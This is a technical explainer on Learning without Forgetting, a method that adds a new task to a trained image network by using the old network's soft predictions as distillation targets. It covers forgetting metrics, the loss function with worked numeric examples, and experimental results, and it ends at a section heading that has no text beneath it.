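# Learning without Forgetting: adding a task to a trained network with the old network's predictions as targets

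## Catastrophic forgetting and how it is measured

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) adds a new task to a trained neural network without using the data from its old task. Li and Hoiem (2016) proposed the method for image classification networks in *Learning without Forgetting*. While the network trains on the new images, the old network's predictions for those images serve as extra targets. The method addresses catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of old-task performance caused by training on a new task. Li and Hoiem give two examples of systems that need to learn something new while keeping their old abilities. A household robot comes able to recognise common objects and has to learn the particular objects in one house. A camera system on a building site recognises safety vests and hard hats, and the superintendent wants it to detect unsafe footwear as well.

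### What is inside an image network

An image network passes pixel values through a stack of layers, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable weights, also called parameters. The layers compute features, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) defines as patterns in the data, such as curvature, that a layer encodes as directions in the space of its activations. Deeper layers encode more abstract patterns. The final layer, called the output layer, turns the last set of features into one score per class and then into probabilities that add up to one.

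AlexNet, the network Li and Hoiem used most, has seven layers of shared parameters below a single output layer, which has 1,000 classes for the ImageNet dataset. Adding a task means attaching a second output layer beside the first. The new layer needs one weight for each pairing of a new class with a unit in the last shared layer, and these weights are a very small percentage of the whole network. The old and new tasks both use the parameters in the seven shared layers.

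An object detector locates objects as well as classifying them. For each of many candidate regions, it produces the coordinates of a box and a score for every class. Most regions contain nothing of interest, so a typical detector also has a background class for everything not on its list. Some designs have no background class and give such regions a low score in every class instead. The background class makes a detector harder to extend to new classes, because unlabelled objects of the old classes in the new images count as background.

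### Why training on a new task damages the old one

Training works by small steps. A loss function measures how wrong the network's answers are, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the weights a little the other way. Write g_new for the gradient of the new task's loss, g_old for that of the old task's loss, and η for the step size. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, show that one step on the new task changes the old loss by approximately

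ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

where the dot is the inner product of the two gradients. If they point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the old task improves for free. If they point in opposing directions, the old loss goes up. Nothing in the new task's loss registers the damage, and computing g_old takes old data. *Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning with Dynamic Gradient Guidance* (2025) puts the cause of forgetting exactly there, in the missing old-task gradients.

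The formula is a first-order approximation for one small step, and real training takes thousands, but it still predicts fairly well which knowledge is lost. Yang and colleagues trained five language models on exam questions the models had answered wrongly, then retested them on questions they had previously answered correctly. Among the retested questions whose gradients opposed the new training, the researchers compared the third with the strongest opposition to the third with the weakest. On a general-knowledge test, one model with 1.5 billion parameters forgot 137 questions in the strongest third and 4 in the weakest. Most of the other comparisons look similar, though one model on a medical test forgot 32 and 28. The numbers do not carry over to image networks, but the derivation uses nothing specific to language.

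Masip and colleagues explain the same damage through changes to the network's internal features. An old output layer reads each feature in a particular direction and at a particular strength. New training can rotate or shrink the feature, and the old output layer, which is not updated, then no longer reads it correctly. In their simplified mathematical model, a feature that the new task never activates receives no gradient and stays where it was, unless the optimiser also shrinks unused weights. The worst damage is to features that both tasks activate but use in conflicting ways. A moderately similar new task can therefore do more harm than a very different one. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) reports that forgetting grew as the second task moved from a copy of the first to its exact reverse. This is consistent with the model, because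 a reversed task conflicts with the original rather than being unrelated to it.

Masip and colleagues tested whether adjusting an old task's output layer to follow the moved features could repair the task. They used a vision transformer, a type of image network, that had learned five two-class tasks in turn. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only marginally for the others, which suggests that the features had faded. They call the result preliminary. In *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, Zhu and Jin (2026) describe a further cause of forgetting when all classes share one output layer: updates that make room for new classes also distort the boundaries between old ones.

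McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989, well before deep learning. They trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, and then on the 17 matching sums involving two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new sums, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen also modelled an experiment in which people memorise pairs of words and then learn new partners for the same cue words. People kept most of the old pairs, but the network lost nearly all of them, according to *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024). Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in a family of memory models, and none of the variants he tried solved it. Goodfellow,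 Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, tested the networks of their day and found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and remembering the old.

### Three standard ways to add a task

Fine-tuning trains the network further on the new data alone, with nothing added to protect the old task. It changes the shared parameters and the new output layer but leaves the old output layer fixed. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate to limit how far the shared parameters drift, and Li and Hoiem used between a fiftieth and a tenth of the original rate. Lowering the rate protects the old task only weakly. When they added bird species to a network trained on ImageNet, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the old task by 6.1 points. Cutting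 the learning rate of the shared parameters by another factor of ten recovered only 1.3 of those points and lowered accuracy on the new task by 2.1 points.

Feature extraction freezes the old network and trains only new layers on top of it. This leaves performance on the old task unchanged, but the new layers can only use features learned for the old task.

Joint training uses old and new data together, so gradients from both update the shared parameters throughout training. Its performance is the usual reference for what is attainable.

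The drawbacks of adding a task are clear when it is unlike the old one. Li and Hoiem took an AlexNet that recognised 365 kinds of scene with 51.7% accuracy and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird as well.

| | Old accuracy (scenes) | New accuracy (birds) | Old data needed | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 43.3% | 35.8% | none | low |
| Feature extraction | 51.7% | 22.5% | none | lowest |
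| Joint training | 50.2% | 36.3% | images and labels | highest |

Even joint training lost 1.5 points on scenes, presumably because no single set of shared parameters served both tasks perfectly. The contrast is much smaller when the tasks are similar. When the same researchers added the 20 everyday categories of the PASCAL VOC dataset to an ImageNet network, fine-tuning lowered the old task's score by only 1.7 points, and feature extraction scored just 0.2 points below fine-tuning on the new one.

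The tension in the table is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) explains that large weight changes disrupt what the network has learned, but a network held too stable cannot learn anything new. Keeping a separate fine-tuned copy of the network for each task avoids this conflict, but storage and running time then grow with every task.

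Joint training requires the old data, which may be, in Li and Hoiem's words, "unrecorded, proprietary, or simply too cumbersome" to use. Someone who downloads a trained network often gets the weights without the images. Size is also an obstacle, since the scene dataset has about 1.6 million training images and the bird dataset that was to be added has 5,994. Joint training also needs separate passes through the shared layers for the old and new images, and those passes take the most computation.

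### Accuracy, box overlap and mAP

For a classifier, accuracy is the percentage of test images for which the highest-scoring class is the right one. A detector's predicted box can be roughly right, so detection also needs a measure of overlap. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. For example, if the true box is ten units square and a predicted box of the same size sits two units too far to the left, they share 80 square units and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67.

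A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a labelled object reaches a chosen threshold. A second box on the same object counts as an error. For each class, one sorts the detections from most to least confident and computes the precision (the fraction of detections so far that are correct) and the recall (the fraction of labelled objects found so far) at each point in the list. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision, or mAP, is its average over all classes, given here out of 100.

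A detector's score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. *Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026) follows common practice in using a threshold of 0.5 for PASCAL VOC and an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 for COCO, a harder dataset with 80 classes. *Class-Incremental Learning of Plant and Disease Detection* (2023) specifies that the COCO average uses ten thresholds. The misplaced box above would pass the lowest four and fail the other six. We can therefore tell little about which detector is better by comparing a COCO score of 40 with a VOC score of 70.

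### Three measures of preservation

Any of these scores can show how much old-task performance the network has kept, but only against a chosen baseline. Let A be the old-task score after training on the new task, and A₀ the original network's score. Let J be the old-task score after joint training, and F the score after fine-tuning.

- Points lost: A₀ − A
- Gap to joint training: J − A
- Share of fine-tuning's loss avoided: (A − F) / (A₀ − F)

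The simplest measure of forgetting is how many points a network's score on the old task drops after it learns a new one. Some researchers divide this drop by the starting score, because raw points understate forgetting in networks that started with low scores. A fall from 80 to 70 is larger in points than a fall from 40 to 32, but smaller as a proportion of the starting score (12.5% versus 20%). Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) use a relative measure in *The Importance of Being Lazy* because they compare models with different performance levels.

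Papers on object detectors tend to report the gap to joint training, often as a percentage of the joint score. For example, *YOLO-IOD* (2025) includes a result for a detector that learned 40 COCO classes and then the other 40 in batches of ten. It finished at 36.8 mAP, 21.7% below joint training, which puts the joint score at about 47. This gap covers all 80 classes, so it combines forgetting with failure to learn the new classes well. The review *Continual Object Detection* (2022) recommends reporting separate gaps for old and new classes. It also warns that the gap is meaningful only when both networks were trained with the same regime and software framework.

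A claim of "several times less forgetting" describes the share of loss avoided, though that name appears less often. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a language model lost 4.3 points from its peak while the baseline lost 18.5, so the method avoided about 77% of the baseline's loss. A careless baseline makes a method look better on this measure. In Li and Hoiem's bird experiment, fine-tuning lost 6.1 points on ImageNet if they first trained the new output layer by itself, and 14.5 if they skipped that step. A method that lost 3 points would have avoided 51% of the loss by the first baseline and 79% by the second.

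All three measures record what the network can do right after the new training. Another approach is to measure how quickly it relearns the old task, which can give a different result. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared four training algorithms on handwritten digits. Networks trained with RMSProp retained far more than the rest, but those trained with plain gradient descent relearned fastest. Relearning requires the old data, so it is of little help to someone who no longer has them.

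An invented example shows how much the three measures can differ. A classifier scores 80% on its old task. After training on a new task, it scores 20% on the old one with fine-tuning, 72% with joint training, and 68% with some protective method. The method has avoided 48 of the 60 points that fine-tuning lost, or 80%, and is only 4 points short of joint training. Each of these measures makes the method look successful. But it has also lost 12 points, which raises the number of mistakes from 20 to 32 in every 100 images. Suppose a more careful experimenter then gets 65% with fine-tuning and 79% with joint training on the same network. The method still scores 68% and has still lost 12 points, but its gap to joint training has grown to 11 points, and the share of fine-tuning's loss that it avoids has dropped to 20%.

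## How Learning without Forgetting works

Learning without Forgetting adds a term for the old task to the fine-tuning loss, which otherwise has none. This term increases as the network's old-task outputs on the new images move away from the old network's outputs.

### The procedure

Li and Hoiem divide the weights into three groups: the shared parameters θ_s, the old output layer θ_o and the new output layer θ_n. When the network that recognises 365 kinds of scene has to learn 200 species of bird, the only training data are bird photographs with species labels.

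The first step is to run the old network on each of the 5,994 bird photographs and record the 365 scene probabilities it produces. These probabilities, about 2.2 million in all, are the soft targets. Some will look odd because a close-up of a sparrow may not show any scene, but the method uses them anyway.

One can also keep a frozen copy of the old network and compute the targets during training instead of storing them, as Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) do in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-observation*. Li and Hoiem also kept a copy when they applied the method to tracking objects in video, because new images kept arriving after the network had begun to change. The copy adds computation to every training step, but it can process the same randomly cropped version of an image as the network being trained.

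Next, the new output layer is added beside the old one. Its weights are random, so its species predictions are meaningless, and the gradients from its large errors would disturb the shared parameters for no benefit. Li and Hoiem therefore start with a warm-up stage, freezing θ_s and θ_o and training only θ_n until it converges. Warm-up mattered much less for LwF than for fine-tuning. In the experiment that added birds to an ImageNet network, skipping it lowered LwF's performance on the old task by only 1.2 points.

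The last stage trains all three groups of parameters together. Unlike in fine-tuning, this includes the old output layer. If training on the new task rotates a shared feature, the old layer can adjust its weights to match, so long as its outputs stay near the recorded ones.

Each image passes through the shared layers once to compute the errors for both output layers, so training takes only slightly longer than fine-tuning. To add a third task, one repeats the procedure with the updated network as the old one and records new outputs for both earlier tasks.

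Li and Hoiem decided how long to train by measuring accuracy only on held-out images from the new task, as anyone without the old data would have to do. They acknowledge that this favours the new task.

### The loss function

In the last stage, the loss for one image is

L = L_new + λ L_old + R

L_new is the ordinary classification loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct species. It is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, and 0.01 when it is 0.99. R is weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, with a coefficient of 0.0005. The number λ sets how much weight the old task's outputs get. Li and Hoiem normally set it to 1, but used 1.6 for tracking. They found that both tasks sometimes suffered when λ was too large or too small.

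L_old is the distillation loss. Write p_i for the recorded probability of old class i, and q_i for the probability that the network in training now gives to that class. The loss compares softened versions of the two:

p′_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

q′_i = q_i^(1/T) / Σ_j q_j^(1/T)

L_old = −Σ_i p′_i log q′_i

The sums run over all the old classes. L_old is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, and it is smallest when they are equal. Li and Hoiem's printed formula also sets L_old equal to minus the cross-entropy, which is a sign error. With several old tasks, L_old is computed separately for each and the results are added.

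T is the temperature, which Li and Hoiem set to 2 after a search on held-out data. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 2 the formula takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results so they add up to one, which raises small probabilities relative to large ones.

The idea comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* explains it with handwritten digits. A network may assign one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and do the reverse for another 2. The ratios between these probabilities contain information about which 2s resemble which other digits, but the probabilities are too close to zero to affect the loss. At a temperature of T = 2, they become roughly 0.001 and 0.00003, and at higher temperatures they are larger still.

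### A worked example

Suppose the old task has three classes, beach, harbour and car park, and the new-task image shows a gull. The numbers here are invented.

| | Beach | Harbour | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Current probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Recorded, softened at T = 2 | 0.703 | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| Current, softened at T = 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |

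To get the third row, take the square roots of the first, which are 0.949, 0.300 and 0.100, and divide each by their sum, 1.349. The distillation loss is then

L_old = −(0.703 ln 0.473 + 0.222 ln 0.334 + 0.074 ln 0.193) ≈ 0.893

A perfect match would still give a loss of 0.775, because the target is spread over several classes. The excess, 0.118, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Hess and colleagues use as their distillation loss. Training is the same with either loss, because the 0.775 does not depend on the current weights and so adds nothing to the gradient.

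The raw class scores behind these probabilities are called logits, and z_i is the logit of class i. The probability q_i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes, and dividing every logit by T first gives exactly the softened q′_i above. Hinton and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss on each logit has a simple form:

∂L_old/∂z_i = (q′_i − p′_i) / T

In the example, the gradients are −0.115 for beach, +0.056 for harbour and +0.059 for car park. Since training moves against the gradient, the distillation loss pushes the beach score up and the other two down.

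When the last stage begins, the shared layers and the old output layer have not changed, so the current old-task outputs equal the recorded ones except for random variation from dropout. The distillation gradients are close to zero, so the first weight updates come mostly from the new-task loss. The distillation loss counteracts these changes only once the old-task outputs have drifted from the recorded ones.

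The temperature affects which departures from the old network's predictions the distillation loss corrects most strongly. Without softening, the three gradients would be −0.30, +0.21 and +0.09, and car park would receive 30% of the downward push. At T = 2 it receives 52%, because a higher temperature gives more weight to relative changes, and car park's probability has grown tenfold while harbour's has grown roughly threefold.

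At very high temperatures the loss has a simpler form. Let v_i be the recorded logits and N the number of classes, and shift both sets of logits so that each averages zero. Since exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T when T is large, the gradient becomes approximately

(z_i − v_i) / (N T²)

This is proportional to the gradient of a squared difference between the logits. Car park would now get 88% of the downward push. Hinton and colleagues point out that matching very negative logits may not be desirable, because the original training barely constrains them and they could be mostly noise. In their digit experiments, a very small network learned best from the larger one at temperatures between 2.5 and 4.

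The approximation also shows that gradients shrink roughly as 1/T². Hinton and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying the distillation loss by T² when training also uses real labels. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) include this factor in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, but Li and Hoiem omit it. At T = 2 the factor is 4, so their λ = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.25 in a program that includes it. Comparing values of λ between papers therefore requires checking whether each loss includes the factor.

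These details seem to matter little to the result. Li and Hoiem also tried the absolute difference between old and new outputs, the squared difference, and cross-entropy without softening. The distillation loss at T = 2 performed slightly better, and they conclude that constraining the old outputs is important but that the choice of how to measure the change is not crucial. Furlanello, Zhao and colleagues (2016) proposed nearly the same method in the same year, in *Active Long Term Memory Networks*. They used a squared difference, which has no temperature to choose.

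### What a pseudo-label leaves out

A pseudo-label replaces the recorded probabilities with a single class. In the example, beach has the highest probability, so the target is 1 for beach and 0 for the other two classes. The ordinary classification loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.511, and its gradients are −0.40 for beach, +0.30 for harbour and +0.10 for car park.

In the next table, the current probabilities stay at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 while the old network's recorded outputs vary. Each cell lists the values for beach, harbour and car park in that order. Softening shrinks the gradients in the middle column, so only their signs and proportions are comparable between columns.

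| Recorded probabilities | Gradients, soft target at T = 2 | Gradients, pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | −0.115, +0.056, +0.059 | −0.40, +0.30, +0.10 |
| 0.90, 0.01, 0.09 | −0.115, +0.130, −0.015 | −0.40, +0.30, +0.10 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | +0.053, −0.004, −0.049 | −0.40, +0.30, +0.10 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.40, +0.30, +0.10 |

The pseudo-label gives the same gradients in every row because beach is always the old network's top class. It discards the old network's ranking of the other classes. In the second row, the soft target raises the car park score slightly, while the pseudo-label lowers it. The pseudo-label also discards the old network's uncertainty. In the third row, beach was the top class by only a small margin, so the soft target lowers the beach score, while the pseudo-label raises it.

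In the bottom row, which matters most for preservation, the current outputs already match the recorded ones, so the soft target leaves them unchanged. The pseudo-label still pushes them towards complete certainty, which changes the outputs but can improve the classifier. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, treats this push as the method's advantage because it encourages a classifier to place the boundaries between classes where there are few examples. On handwritten digits, training with pseudo-labels cut the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the network's outputs on unlabelled images from 0.035 to 0.007. With only 100 labelled digits, it lowered the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2%.

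Researchers use the term "pseudo-label" in different ways. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) use it for both kinds of target, which they call soft and hard. Both worked well in their experiments, with soft ones slightly better on images unlike the original training data. Here, "pseudo-label" always means a hard target, which in a detector is a box with a class.

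### Knowledge distillation and self-training

Soft targets and pseudo-labels are kinds of target. Knowledge distillation and self-training are training procedures, and each can use either kind, although distillation normally uses soft targets.

Knowledge distillation transfers the behaviour of one trained model, the teacher, to another, the student. Hinton and colleagues wanted to compress a large network, or a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, into a single network that takes little compute to run. In their digit experiment, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also learned to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20. This step can use the original training images or an entirely unlabelled set.

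Self-training uses a classifier's own predictions to improve it at the same task. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard loop. The classifier trains on a small labelled set, then assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled examples on which it is most confident. These examples are added to the training set, the classifier trains again, and the process repeats until no suitable examples remain. The real labels stay in the training set throughout, but early mistakes can still compound because each round learns from the previous round's pseudo-labels.

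| | Source of the targets | Images | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge distillation | a separate trained model, often larger | the original training set or unlabelled images | give a new model the same behaviour |
| Self-training | the latest version of the classifier | unlabelled images, usually the confident ones | get better at the same task |
| Learning without Forgetting | a frozen copy from before the new training | all the new task's images | keep the old task while adding another |

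Li and Hoiem describe LwF as a hybrid of knowledge distillation and fine-tuning. It uses the distillation loss, but whereas a distilled student usually starts with random weights and learns to match its teacher, an LwF network starts as an exact copy of its teacher and moves away from it when trained on the new task.

Amini and colleagues write that self-training has to select its examples because, if the classifier labelled all the unlabelled data at once, the next classifier would perform identically to the first. That would defeat the purpose of self-training, which is to improve the classifier. LwF differs because it aims to keep performance on the old task the same, so it copies the old network's output on every image, however uncertain that output is.

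### The argument in five premises

Why should matching scene probabilities on photographs of birds keep a network good at recognising scenes? The case for it needs five premises.

1. If the network's outputs on old-task inputs do not change, neither does its old-task accuracy.
2. Holding the outputs in place on new-task images also holds them in place on old-task images.
3. The old and new answers do not compete with each other.
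4. The old network's predictions on new images are worth copying.
5. One set of shared parameters can serve both tasks.

**A network's accuracy can't change if its outputs stay the same.** Accuracy depends only on the outputs and the labels. If a new network gives the same outputs as the old one on every test image, it gets the same images right and wrong, even if its weights are completely different. The same goes for a detector's mAP, which depends only on its boxes, classes and scores.

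If few predictions on the old task change, accuracy on that task can fall only slightly. For example, if the old and new networks choose the same class for 97% of the old test images, their accuracies can differ by at most 3 percentage points, since only predictions for the other 3% can change from right to wrong or the reverse. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the outputs are the same, because new mistakes can cancel out corrected ones.

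The old network's accuracy is usually the ceiling on the old task, because the new network is trained to match the old one's predictions, including its mistakes. The distillation loss doesn't distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones. Stanton and colleagues note that a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it.

A student can be more accurate than its teacher because, in practice, it does not match the teacher perfectly. Stanton and colleagues distilled an image network into another of identical design and found that the student was more accurate than its teacher when it had relatively few images to learn from. With more images, it matched the teacher more closely and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise reports that agreement between such pairs always fell short of 100%, although there the students that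 agreed more tended to gain more from distillation. An LwF network might also exceed its old accuracy if the new images teach it features that help with the old task, but the distillation loss gives no reason to expect this.

Joint training isn't limited in this way, since it learns from the old labels directly and can find features that only become useful when both sets of data are present. Hess and colleagues measured the difference by randomly splitting a 100-class subset of ImageNet into four parts and training on one part after another. At the end they froze the network and trained a new output layer on all the data, so the score reflects the quality of the features. Training with no protection against forgetting scored 78.3%, LwF scored 79.9%, and training at each stage on all the data so far scored 82.8%. Combining the features of copies saved after each part, which rules out forgetting,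 scored only 80.6%, close to LwF's score. They conclude that distillation retains what the old network had learned, and that most of the remaining gap to joint training has another cause.

Learning without Forgetting assumes that keeping the network's outputs stable on new-task images will also keep them stable on old-task images. No mathematical rule guarantees this, since two functions can agree on every photograph of a bird and disagree on every photograph of a kitchen. Stanton and colleagues list the same problem among the possible reasons why students fail to match their teachers, since the images used for distillation may not be enough to distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one. Li and Hoiem concede that new-task images may be a "poor sampling of the original task domain" and rely on experiments to show that the method works anyway.

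Another digit experiment by Hinton and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. They removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student at first got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, mostly because the constant that the output layer adds to the score for 3 was too low. After the researchers raised it, the student got only 14 wrong. The teacher's soft targets for other digits had conveyed almost everything the student needed to recognise a 3.

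In a second test, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. It got 47.3% of all test digits wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction. These results are encouraging for LwF, but handwritten 7s resemble handwritten 3s far more than photos of birds resemble photos of kitchens. The researchers also chose their corrections using test images of all the digits, which someone without the old data could not do.

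Furlanello and colleagues are more pessimistic. They distinguish between losing the old labels and losing the old images. The old network can supply the labels, but they argue that if the new images come from a different distribution, fully preserving the old task also requires storing old images or generating substitutes.

When each task has its own output layer, old and new answers do not compete, because each layer's probabilities add up to one separately. The network can give gull a probability close to 1 and still give beach a probability of 0.90 for the same image. This is the task-incremental setting, in which someone specifies the task at test time. In the class-incremental setting, beach, harbour, car park and gull share a single set of probabilities. The target for an image labelled gull is then a probability of 1 for gull, which leaves nothing for the other three classes.

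The old network's predictions can be useful targets even when they are wrong. If the scene network gives a photo of a sparrow a high probability of being a forest path, that probability reflects how the network responds to leaves and branches, and preserving this response may help it recognise real forest paths later. The predictions do have to depend on features that matter for the old task. Li and Hoiem expected handwritten digits to produce poor targets for an ImageNet network for this reason, and the method did do poorly there. Correctness becomes important when objects from the old classes appear in the new images, as they often do in object detection, because a pseudo-label then serves as the true answer and training copies any mistake in it.

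**One set of shared parameters can serve both tasks.** Furlanello and colleagues argue that many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs, so the hidden layers can change to suit the new task without disturbing the old one. This is also why the method constrains outputs instead of weights. Li and Hoiem add that many small changes to the weights can add up to a large change in the outputs, so staying close to the old weights doesn't guarantee the old behaviour. How well shared parameters can serve both tasks depends on the network and the tasks. Where even joint training loses old-task accuracy, as it did with scenes and birds, a better distillation loss would not remove the conflict.

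The distillation loss can help identify which premise has failed. If the network closely matches the recorded outputs on held-out new images but old-task accuracy has still dropped, the new images did not constrain the behaviour the old task depends on. If the network cannot match those outputs without doing badly on the new task, the two tasks are competing for the same probabilities or the same weights.

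## What the first experiments preserved

Li and Hoiem tested the method on AlexNet and the deeper, 16-layer VGG. Newer designs have long since replaced both, and a current network might keep more or less of its performance on the old task. The first results appeared in 2016. For a longer version in 2017, Li and Hoiem repeated the experiments with stricter validation and generally longer training, and the figures below come from that version.

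### The task pairs

The old task was either ImageNet or Places365, the dataset of 365 kinds of scene. Li and Hoiem downloaded both trained networks from public sources, as most users of the method would. They then added one of four new tasks:

- PASCAL VOC has 5,717 training images, and its 20 categories are broader versions of ImageNet classes.
- The bird dataset, known as CUB, is unlike both old tasks because it contains only birds, and fine details distinguish the species.
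- MIT Scenes has 5,360 images of indoor scenes and is close to Places365.
- MNIST consists of handwritten digits, which have nothing to do with ImageNet's classes.

The scores are percentages of images classified correctly, except for VOC. VOC images can have several labels, so the VOC score is mean average precision for image classification, not object detection.

Each score is the average of three runs. Li and Hoiem warn that one or two extra epochs (passes through the training images) can change a result, and they don't report how much the runs varied in their main comparison, so differences of two or three tenths of a point are best treated as ties.

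LwF, fine-tuning and joint training all started from the same network, whose new output layer had already been warmed up. For each pair of tasks, they also used the same learning rate and number of epochs, which the researchers chose by new-task accuracy alone.

### Old-task accuracy

Li and Hoiem report LwF's scores in full and every other method's as a difference from LwF's. Adding a method's difference to LwF's score gives that method's score. The old-task score for feature extraction is the same as the original network's.

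| Network, old task → new task | Original | LwF | Fine-tuning | Joint training | Share of fine-tuning's loss avoided by LwF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet → VOC | 57.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 | 56.9 | 53% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet → indoor scenes | 57.1 | 55.9 | 53.9 | 56.4 | 63% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet → birds | 57.0 | 54.7 | 50.9 | 55.3 | 62% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet → digits | 57.1 | 49.8 | 47.0 | 57.0 | 28% |
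| AlexNet, Places365 → VOC | 51.7 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 51.3 | 67% |
| AlexNet, Places365 → indoor scenes | 51.7 | 50.9 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 72% |
| AlexNet, Places365 → birds | 51.7 | 47.9 | 43.3 | 50.2 | 55% |
| VGG, ImageNet → indoor scenes | 68.7 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 70.9 | 68% |
| VGG, ImageNet → birds | 68.8 | 60.6 | 50.7 | 68.6 | 55% |

LwF preserved more old-task performance than fine-tuning in all nine cases. With the digits excluded, it avoided 53% to 72% of the drop that fine-tuning caused. These percentages are less precise where the drop is small. In the first row, a change of 0.1 in LwF's score would move the percentage by six points.

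The share of fine-tuning's loss that LwF avoided varies much less than LwF's own loss. LwF avoided 55% of the loss both when adding birds to Places365 on AlexNet and when adding birds to ImageNet on VGG, but it lost 3.8 points in the first case and 8.2 in the second. Plain fine-tuning lost less than 8.2 points when adding birds to ImageNet on AlexNet. Apart from the digits, LwF's loss was always between about a quarter and a half of fine-tuning's, so it was large wherever fine-tuning's was large. Someone without the old data can't measure how large fine-tuning's loss is.

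Accuracy on the old task fell most when the new task was unlike it. With LwF, accuracy on Places365 fell by 0.8 points when indoor scenes were added and by 3.8 points when birds were added. Li and Hoiem attribute the larger drop to the difference between the bird images and those in Places365.

LwF was the wrong method for the digits. Li and Hoiem also tried freezing AlexNet's five shared convolutional layers, which detect local patterns across the image, and fine-tuning only the other two shared layers, which are fully connected. That network scored 56.8% on ImageNet and 99.1% on digits. LwF scored 49.8% and 99.3%, which is seven points lower on the old task and 0.2 points higher on the new one.

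### An independent repeat, and the effect of warm-up

In *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning* (2017), Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues reran LwF on AlexNet as a baseline for their own method. They recorded the old network's outputs for ten cropped or mirrored variants of each new image. The old task was either ImageNet or a much smaller flower dataset of 2,040 images. For the flower task, the network had started from ImageNet weights.

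| Old task → new task | Original | LwF, old | Fine-tuning, old | Loss avoided | LwF, new | Fine-tuning, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → indoor scenes | 57.0 | 55.4 | 48.0 | 82% | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| ImageNet → birds | 57.0 | 54.4 | 41.3 | 83% | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| ImageNet → flowers | 57.0 | 55.6 | 50.8 | 77% | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| Flowers → indoor scenes | 86.4 | 83.7 | 61.6 | 89% | 62.2 | 63.9 |
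| Flowers → birds | 86.4 | 82.0 | 66.6 | 78% | 52.2 | 57.5 |

LwF's old-task scores are within half a point of the earlier ones on the two pairs that both groups tested. The shares are much higher only because fine-tuning did worse. On ImageNet and birds, its old-task score fell to 41.3%, whereas Li and Hoiem measured 50.9%.

Warm-up probably explains most of the gap. When Li and Hoiem skipped that stage, their fine-tuned networks scored 42.5% on ImageNet after training on birds and 49.8% after indoor scenes, close to the scores in the repeat. Compared with this weaker baseline, their LwF networks avoid 84% of the loss on both pairs, so the two groups agree about LwF. Fine-tuning with warm-up is easy to do, so about three fifths is a fairer estimate than 84% of the share of the loss that LwF avoids.

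An experiment by Furlanello and colleagues shows that adding an untrained output layer can interfere with an existing one even when their tasks do not conflict. They trained a small linear network on a task, then attached a second output layer and trained the network through it on the same task. The ideal solution was to relearn the output layer and leave the shared layer unchanged, but training altered the shared layer every time and interfered with the first output layer. Training both output layers together avoided the problem.

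Skipping warm-up lowered LwF's accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.7 points when the new task was indoor scenes, and on Places365 by 0.2 points when it was VOC. It lowered fine-tuning's accuracy by 4.1 and 6.1 points in the same two cases. LwF can recover because its distillation loss pulls the outputs back toward the original network's when they drift. Rannen Triki and colleagues saw a similar recovery in their method, which adds a second penalty to LwF's loss. Early in training on birds, the network's features for flower images moved quickly away from the original ones, and later they moved part of the way back.

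### Did LwF also help the new task?

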